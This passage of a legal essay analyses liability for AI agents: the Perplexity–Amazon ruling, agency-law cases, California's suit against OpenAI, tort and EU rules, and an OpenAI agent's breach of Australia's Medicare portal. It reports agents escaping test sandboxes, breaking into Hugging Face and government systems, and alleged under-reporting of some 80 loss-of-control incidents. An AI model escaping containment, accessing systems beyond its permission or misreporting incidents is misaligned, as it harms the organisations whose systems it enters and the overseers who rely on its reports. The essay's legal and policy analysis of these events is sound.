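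The panel traced the messages to decide who accesses Amazon's computers. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the page. The browser on the user's computer then makes the requests to Amazon. On this record, Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so the panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity does not. *Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion, because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused its analysis on permission.

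The panel also cited the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. It warned that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" as Perplexity's accomplices. It also thought an injunction would do more harm than good. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith's view that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

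The panel ruled narrowly, on a preliminary record, on who would probably win. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The panel left open whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether it might be liable in tort, and whether on other facts it might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. In a footnote, the panel said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

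The weak point in the court's reasoning is how much depends on where the software runs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agents are moving off users' machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, works on its own virtual computer. The same customer could give such an agent the same order with the same password, and the court's reason for sparing the provider would no longer apply. Ropes & Gray already tells AI companies that they run less risk if the user's device stays the point of contact. That advice is sensible for AI companies, but it does not protect website owners.

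The ruling would not have helped OpenAI much over Hugging Face, where no customer's browser stood between the developer's agents and the victim.

### What follows from each answer

| Who "accesses" the site? | A website owner who wants to exclude agents | A user who wants a machine to act for them |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Has no hacking claim against the agent's maker; must block the agent, close accounts or sue customers | Can choose any tool, but answers for what it does |
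| The company behind the agent | Can exclude an agent by writing to one company, and sue if it continues | Can use only the agents that each site allows |
| The software | Has nobody to sue under the Act | Risks little, but so does anyone who sends an agent to do harm |

The Ninth Circuit chose the top row for the Assistant, which helps Perplexity but could expose its customers to legal claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. The panel worried about criminalising them, which suggests that judges would resist such claims. But its reasoning treats users as the people who accessed Amazon's computers, and Amazon has told them not to use agents there.

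The line between the top two rows is also hard to find. Goldman recalls *Cablevision*, in which a court held that customers of a remote recording service made the copies because they pressed the button. He contrasts it with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers buy seats quickly. The facts remain unclear, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers operated the software and RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocking. A provider that helps its users enough counts as the one acting, but nobody can yet say how much help that takes.

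### The companies' best arguments

Amazon's case is strongest on openness. Amazon says an agent that shops for other people should identify itself and accept a refusal, just as a delivery app does not take orders for a restaurant that does not want to take part. Whether the law should require agents to identify themselves is a separate question. The Assistant also sends pictures of private account pages to a company with which Amazon has no agreement. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports that Amazon, in asking for a rehearing, argued that the ruling had weakened site owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". This concern is reasonable, because a shop that cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief with the customer's password will have trouble stopping the thief.

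Perplexity answers that a browser belongs to the person using it. Apple's Safari can fill in an address and card number at Amazon's checkout, and nobody thinks Apple has visited the store. The customer has a valid account and is spending their own money. Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising and upselling, which work on people but not on an agent that buys only what the customer requested. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites, and some of the brands sold there have complained that Amazon didn't ask them first.

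The Safari comparison only partly supports Perplexity. Safari fills in a form that the customer has chosen to submit, whereas Perplexity's servers process each page and select the next click. That seems closer to a personal shopper on the telephone than to a browser. Wu makes a better argument for Perplexity, based on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money, against his department's policy, and the Supreme Court held that this was not hacking because he was entitled to use the database. Wu sees Amazon's ban in the same way, because the customer may use the site and Amazon objects only to the tool. But the Court expressly left open whether limits in contracts or policies can ever make access unauthorised, and the case did not involve an outside company that had received a letter telling it to stay away.

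On balance, Amazon has a fair complaint but chose a poor statute for it, because a law that can send people to prison is a clumsy way to decide which shopping assistants a store must allow.

### From hacking law to contract

Amazon petitioned on 18 August for a rehearing by a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit, and the court refused on 10 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misstating to the appeals court what its own servers do. The August ruling depends on that point, so a proven misstatement could undo it.

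The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

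Contract law can work against automated visitors. LinkedIn failed to persuade the Ninth Circuit that hiQ's scraping of public profiles was hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Contract law is harder for Amazon to use because its most obvious contracts are with its shoppers. Amazon is entitled to close the account of anyone who sends in an agent, but Wu finds no sign in the record that it has done so to any user of the Assistant. Presumably it doesn't want to penalize its customers.

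### Agents in the legal sense

Under the law of agency, a contract made by an agent binds the principal if the principal authorized the agent to make it or led the other side to believe so. The agent owes the principal loyalty and must pay damages for breaching that duty. Software cannot consent to be an agent, owe a duty or pay damages, so the law treats it as its user's instrument. Because an instrument has no authority of its own, a user cannot get out of a purchase by arguing that the program exceeded its authority, although a contract or consumer law may let the user do so on other grounds.

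*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a simple example of this reasoning. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its website was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 in all. The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to disagree with it.

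*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) was a harder case because the result depended on what someone knew. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, a fault at the exchange emptied its order book, and B2C2's program used a preset fallback price to sell ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A contract made by mistake can fail if the other side knew of the mistake, but no human knew of these trades as they happened.

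Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known and intended from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place, because the software was deterministic, meaning it did only what he had written. He had chosen the extreme price as protection in case market data ran out, not to profit from somebody's error. A majority of the court held that the contracts stood.

This method works less well for an agent built on a language model. Its developers didn't choose the price it will offer in a given deal, so examining what they knew would reveal no knowledge of that deal. Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test might suit AI agents better, since it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the transaction.

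All three courts looked to a person or company rather than to the program itself. It was the deployer in *Moffatt*, the programmer in *Quoine* and the user in *Perplexity*. The airline and the trading firm had each used a program in their own business, so the choice between developer and deployer hardly mattered. With the Assistant, however, the user sets the task while a different party supplies the judgement used to carry it out.

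### When an agent hires an agent

Suppose Ruth asks the agent in her browser to find an out-of-print map for under $200. The agent pays 50 cents to a search agent that a second company runs on its own servers, and gives it Ruth's password for a map dealer's website. The search agent signs in and looks through the stock. The dealer's terms forbid agents, and the dealer had told the second company so in writing a month earlier.

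The dealer has a decent case against the second company. That company's servers contacted the dealer's directly, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Perplexity's favor does not apply, and the letter makes the facts similar to those in *Power Ventures*. The company that made Ruth's browser never accessed the dealer's site, though it may have been careless to build an agent that gives passwords to strangers. Ruth is the least to blame, since she did not know that a second agent existed, but she is the easiest to sue for breach of contract because she accepted the dealer's terms when she opened her account.

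If Ruth had used a human assistant with authority to hire a helper, the helper would be a subagent under agency law, and the assistant would be responsible to Ruth for the helper's conduct. Software can't take on the assistant's legal role, so a court would have to decide whether Ruth or the browser company had hired the search agent, probably based on terms of use that Ruth has not read.

Wu would ask whom the search agent was acting for. It was acting for Ruth, so the second company would presumptively share her permission to enter, whatever the dealer's letter said. The company would lose that protection if it kept a copy of the dealer's catalogue to sell. This test is easier to apply to a long chain of agents than one based on whose server made contact, but it gives the dealer very little say over who enters.

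If the dealer had never sent the letter, Ruth would know the task but not the rule, and the second company's staff might know neither. A court looking for a knowing programmer, as in *Quoine*, would not find one. The dealer would do better under the approach in *Moffatt*, because it could argue that a company selling an agent's services should have made the agent check a site's terms before signing in. But the dealer would first have to discover that the company existed. HaystackID, an electronic evidence firm, observes that records of an agent's conduct may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider. Here there are two providers, and the dealer's own log might show only that somebody signed in with Ruth's password.

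## California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other cases in which its agents escaped from tests. The suit is civil, so Bonta does not have to find a person who meant to hack anyone.

He relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice is fraudulent under this law, the state need only prove that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, which is less than a criminal fraud trial requires. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road or a river, and lets a court order whoever is responsible to remove the danger.

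The nuisance claim is the riskier of the two. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it knowing it was hazardous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing. Bonta has to persuade a judge that badly contained software tests interfere with a public right, not only with the rights of the companies whose systems the agents entered.

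### What Bonta alleges

According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived its customers and the public by telling them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He says the company removed safeguards during tests and then ignored or missed signs that agents had got out.

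*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports the state's claim that about 1,200 agents used a message board and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier targets, including the code repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some of those agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

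Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). How bad this gap is depends on what OpenAI counted. The total might include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that stole credentials, and a company could have honest reasons for not publicising the first.

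Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and alleges that it "failed to substantially comply". He says the company sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the suit survives OpenAI's first objections, his lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath. They could then find out what the other incidents were without relying on what OpenAI chooses to disclose.

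No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI has admitted the escape and the break-in, but whether it misled anyone or obstructed the investigation is in dispute. At least one detail in the complaint is doubtful. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, which does not match OpenAI's published account.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI also points to its technical report, a separate independent report and its notices to affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI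 for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

### Counting violations

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The defendants are the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, so a violation by both would cost $5,000. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation, which the statute does not define.

OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $109 million a day. The last column shows how long OpenAI would take to bring in each sum at that rate.

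| One violation per... | Number | Penalty | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | 46 minutes |
| Action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million | 19 hours |
| Misled customer (invented figure) | 1 million | $5 billion | 46 days |
| Weekly ChatGPT user | 700 million | $3.5 trillion | 88 years |

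The user figure dates from September 2025 and comes from Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). No court would impose the penalty in the bottom row, because most of those users live outside California, few can have read anything about OpenAI's test environments, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

Counting by agent is flawed in a different way, because the developer decides how many agents to run. One fast agent could do the work of 700 and cost OpenAI $5,000.

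The best guide is probably *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted misleading communications and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million, after removing the penalties for sales conversations because nobody had shown what the salespeople said. If a judge follows that approach, Bonta will need to show how often OpenAI put a misleading safety claim in front of Californians. The count would be large for an advertisement but might be very small for a technical policy document on a website.

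Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, seeks more per violation, up to $10,000, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 80 incidents and two defendants would come to only $1.6 million. A fine can deter only if it exceeds what a company saves by testing quickly, and this one is unlikely to unless a court counts violations by customer or communication.

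### The injunction

Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, repay money and surrender profits. OpenAI runs at a loss, so an order to surrender profits may yield little. An injunction could be expensive regardless of the number of violations. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to cut its test machines off from the internet, halt a test whenever an agent gets out, and get an outside inspector's approval before restarting it. Such an order would have applied directly to the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

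OpenAI has shown that it can pause training its most capable models. Bonta notes that it announced a halt on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. OpenAI chose both dates, but under an injunction the judge would decide when to lift the restriction, and ignoring it would be contempt of court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a concession that "safety will be prioritized". A court order would be easier to enforce, because almost any company could claim to have prioritized safety.

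Still, few judges know how to contain an AI agent, and a vague order would be hard to enforce. An injunction would bind OpenAI alone, although its competitors have had similar accidents. Any order could also take years unless Bonta wins a preliminary injunction.

### Suing for an agent's unintended act

Neither of California's claims would compensate Hugging Face for its losses. A victim who wants compensation would normally sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Florida's suit already includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A court would apply a different test to the escape under each of these rules.

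| Claim | What must be foreseeable | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The general kind of harm | Careless conduct that caused the harm |
| Product liability (design, in California) | Usually nothing about the particular act | That the design caused the harm; the maker may then have to justify the design |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | That the activity is highly dangerous even with care | That the defendant carried on the activity and its danger caused the harm |

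In a negligence case it would not help OpenAI that nobody predicted the agents' exact route. A claimant would need to show that a reasonable developer would have expected hacking models to get out and hack somebody. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

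B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Suppose that sealing a test properly costs $2 million and an escape would do $100 million of damage. With a 5% chance of escape, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should pay for the seal. With a 1% chance it is $1 million, and leaving the seal out is not negligent. Each warning that OpenAI received in June and July raised the probability it should have assumed.

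Pusateri's point about other labs would help OpenAI only a little here. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios even though most of the industry had none either.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct, but the defect is hard to identify. According to an article in the National Law Review, developers may resist the usual tests by arguing that nobody can trace a specific output to specific programming. That defence suits a chatbot's bad sentence better than an agent's break-in, because a claimant could criticise engineers' deliberate design choices, such as which tools the agent had and whether it could reach the internet. OpenAI would have a better defence in a claim over Hugging Face, because it was testing the models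 and had not sold the product that did the damage.

Strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally covers work such as blasting with explosives. Bonta's theory would weaken a claimant's argument for including AI testing. If proper safeguards would have prevented the attack, testing is safe enough when a company does it carefully, and negligence is the right claim.

All three leave a gap for victims of hacking, because American courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income after a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. Hugging Face's costs were largely staff time and repairs, so it would have to argue that tampering with its servers and data was damage to property.

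Suppose one company trained the model, a second built the faulty sandbox and a third left its passwords exposed. In California, a victim can usually collect all of its economic losses from any company whose negligence contributed, and that company can pursue the others for their shares. In a product liability case, the businesses that supplied the defective product are liable together in much the same way.

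Liability is harder to assign when nobody knows whose agent did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and one of them hit him in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. A court could apply the same rule to two AI companies whose agents were both loose in a victim's network, though the victim would first have to show that both companies had been careless.

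The chain can also be long inside a single company's system. Jordi Weinstock, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes an agent splitting a task among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct what happened. He, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose a scheme based on medieval English animal law. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that under this scheme owners are responsible for their dogs, and more strictly for dangerous ones, while a wolf is dangerous and has no owner. The Hugging Face agents seem closer to a dangerous dog that got loose, since they had an owner and it came forward, though Farrar offers them as one version of the wolf.

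### Weil's three changes

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary liability gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst accidents. He wants three changes:

- strict liability for harm from advanced AI;
- punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, even when the developer was not malicious or reckless;
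- compulsory liability insurance for companies that train or deploy such systems.

The second is the most unusual. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds its assets, and after a large enough one there might be no court to sue in. Weil would therefore charge developers for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $10 million. If the project also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that a court can deal with, punitive damages of $1 billion for that accident would give the developer an expected liability of $10 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

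The arithmetic is sound, but a court would need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. If a hack caused $5 million in losses, punitive damages would usually stay below $50 million.

The main economic objection to strict liability is that it would stop useful work. Suppose a test is worth 50 to society, the company collects 10 of that, and the expected harm is 20 even after every sensible precaution. Society should want the test, but a company that must pay for all the harm will cancel it. Under a negligence rule, a careful company would go ahead. The objection is strongest for safety research and medicine, where much of the benefit goes to others. It is weaker for a commercial race in which companies duplicate each other's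 work, and a government could subsidise the valuable tests while still holding companies liable for the harm. Negligence also has a weakness, which the economist Steven Shavell described in 1980. Courts examine how carefully someone carried out an activity but seldom consider whether they should have done less of it.

Insurance would make liability effective for small companies that could not otherwise pay a judgment, and an insurer might require good sandboxes before selling a policy. But insurers need past losses to set a price, and those losses must be mostly independent. A flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Several large American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Weil's proposals for compulsory insurance and punitive damages also conflict in California, where insurers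 may not pay punitive damages on a customer's behalf. A compulsory policy there would cover the victim's loss but not the part of the award meant to reflect the risk of catastrophe.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable, within limits, for defective software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the company was careless. If the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

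The directive requires judges to consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the cause was software or an update still under their control. Learning that substantially changes a product can also restart the ten-year period for bringing claims.

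A company can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. An AI developer would struggle to use this defence for unpredictability in general, because that is well known, but it might work for a strange and specific failure.

Hugging Face would get nothing from the directive, because only human beings can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, or the loss of private data. The directive also covers only products that a company has supplied or put into use in the EU, which excludes an internal American test. A family could use it if their personal agent deleted their photographs. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

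### The dispute over an exemption

Weil wants more liability for the largest harms, but an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would reduce it. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and reports. OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic opposed it.

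Supporters reasonably worry that fifty states could set fifty standards, and that developers could be held liable for crimes other people commit with their models. But publishing a safety plan is a weak condition for that protection. California's complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI did not follow the safety plans it published.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Whether the override would affect a suit like Bonta's depends on the bill's wording, because unfair competition and nuisance laws are general laws that also apply to AI. A House Democrat has instead drafted a bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate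 Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The Illinois exemption would not apply to a case like Hugging Face's, because the damage fell far short of $1 billion. It would start to apply at about the size of loss where private insurance becomes hard to find, so victims of a disaster could have a weaker claim than victims of a small accident.

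## An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California can sue it in its home state. Australia's government had a similar complaint, but against a foreign company. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

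OpenAI had given the agent an internal task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the server for Medicare's statistics portal carry out instructions without a password, and read non-public files.

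Services Australia apparently did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it when reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the break-in public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

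The harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) says the portal contained private information, but OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and Albanese said the agent got no personal details. Their account is more plausible, because the portal publishes statistics. OpenAI's agents also got into systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department.

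### Who had to tell Australia?

Australian law probably doesn't require an intruder to report a breach, because reporting duties mostly fall on the organisation that suffers it. Under the Privacy Act, whoever holds personal information must report a breach that is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure have 12 hours to report the worst cyber incidents. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* adds a duty to report ransomware payments.

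Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. But the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to a Californian office that has no duty to pass them to the Australian government.

OpenAI therefore applied its own standard for disclosure. According to Smalley and Greig, it decided that the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". It said it had waited from mid-August to September because it wanted to give the government a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

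The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also suggests protections for companies that report near misses, modelled on existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use what a hacked company tells them.

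OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia, and its records show that it knew about the incident after the first 54. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 29 days. To shorten the first 54, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they run.

The government also lost time. The review found that the government's procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not designed for this kind of incident, and that uncertainty about whether the case was new delayed discussion of its wider implications. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, instead emphasised the review's praise for Australia's cyber security agencies.

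### From "legal consequences" to new laws

Albanese first promised that OpenAI would face legal consequences, according to *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026), published on 24 September. *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

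By November the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties" in future cases, with legislation to follow in 2027. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

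The most likely obstacle is intent, as it was with Hugging Face. Australia's basic hacking offence applies to a person who means to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. The review asks officials to consult the Australian Federal Police and consider a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm that reasonable steps could have stopped. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

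### Making a rule, holding a trial, collecting the fine

Suppose parliament creates that offence and another American agent gets into the portal. Lawyers would have to ask separately whether Australia may make a law covering the act, try the offender and carry out the sentence, because a state can have one of these powers without the next.

A state needs a link to an act before it can legislate about it. The most secure link is territory, when at least part of the act took place within the state. Another is nationality, since states may make rules for their own citizens and companies wherever they go. The most disputed is effects, when the act took place entirely abroad but caused harm at home. The classic case is the *Lotus* (1927), in which a French ship struck a Turkish one on the high seas and eight people died. The world court of the day let Turkey prosecute a French officer, treating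 the Turkish ship as if it were Turkish territory.

Almost any online act can have effects almost anywhere, so critics fear that the effects principle lets every country regulate everyone. Australia would hardly need that principle here, since the agent ran commands on an Australian agency's server. Australia's criminal code covers hacking from abroad that has a result in Australia, but the attorney-general must consent before prosecutors charge a foreigner for acts committed entirely overseas.

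A court needs a defendant to try a case. A human defendant normally has to be in the courtroom. A company appears through its lawyers, and doing business in a country is often enough to bring it before that country's courts.

Borders matter most for enforcement, which means arrests, searches and seizures. The *Lotus* court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American courts generally refuse to collect foreign fines, so Australia could collect a penalty only from OpenAI's assets in Australia, unless the company chose to pay.

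The case of Clearview AI, an American company that copied photographs of faces from the web, shows that one of these stages can happen without the next. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator found that Clearview had broken Australian law and ordered it to delete the images it had collected in the country. A tribunal agreed in 2023 that the law applied to the company. A year later the regulator announced that further action was not warranted.

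An agent's actions can involve more countries than Clearview's did. For example, a user in Brazil could give a task to an American company's agent, which runs in an Irish data centre and breaks into an Australian portal.

| Country | Its link | Ground for making rules | What its police can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Victim | Territory or effects | The company's Australian assets |
| United States | Developer | Nationality; territory, if staff made the mistakes there | Records, offices and staff |
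| Ireland | Server | Territory | The machines |
| Brazil | User | Nationality and territory | The user |

All four countries could legislate. Ireland's claim depends on where a cloud provider had spare capacity, and the provider could move the agent elsewhere mid-task. Brazil can easily arrest the user, but the user may have asked for something harmless. Australia has the greatest interest in the case but has nobody to arrest. The agent has no nationality, unlike a ship, which has a flag, so it gives no country a further basis for jurisdiction.

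The Medicare case was simpler because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. Its business in Australia also gives the government some leverage. The review recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and training there "to maximise leverage", which would in effect bring them within reach of enforcement. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported closer scrutiny of approvals for data centres, which a government can refuse without going to a foreign court.

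### Evidence and suspects abroad

Police who need evidence from another country usually ask for mutual legal assistance. Australian detectives would write a request, and the Attorney-General's Department in Canberra would send it to the Justice Department in Washington. An American prosecutor would then ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce its records, which would travel back the same way.

Bringing in a suspect from another country requires extradition. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. In 2000, Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, came under suspicion for the "Love Bug", a worm that reached millions of computers. The Philippines had no law against such conduct at the time, so prosecutors dropped the case and the United States could not extradite him.

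The requirement does not stop extradition between Australia and the United States for ordinary hacking, which both countries punish. In 2007 Australia extradited Hew Griffiths, who had led an internet software piracy group from his home in New South Wales, nearly four years after an American grand jury indicted him in Virginia. But an Australian "failure to prevent" offence might have no American counterpart unless Congress passes something like the Hawley–Murphy bill. This matters little if the defendant is a company, since companies cannot be extradited. But Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work. Those people mostly live in the United States, so the lack of a matching American offence could prevent their extradition.

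The published figures on speed are old, and they come from different kinds of cases, but the differences are large.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents go from a first foothold to administrator control at Hugging Face | Under 13 hours |
| Services Australia sees OpenAI's email | Almost 36 hours |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| The United States answers a foreign request for evidence | About 10 months on average |
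| Countries in general answer such requests | Usually 6 to 24 months |
| Australia extradites Griffiths after his indictment | Nearly 4 years |

A review group appointed by President Obama reported the ten-month average in 2013, and a Council of Europe committee reported the range of six to 24 months in 2014. Ten months is more than 500 times as long as the agents needed at Hugging Face.

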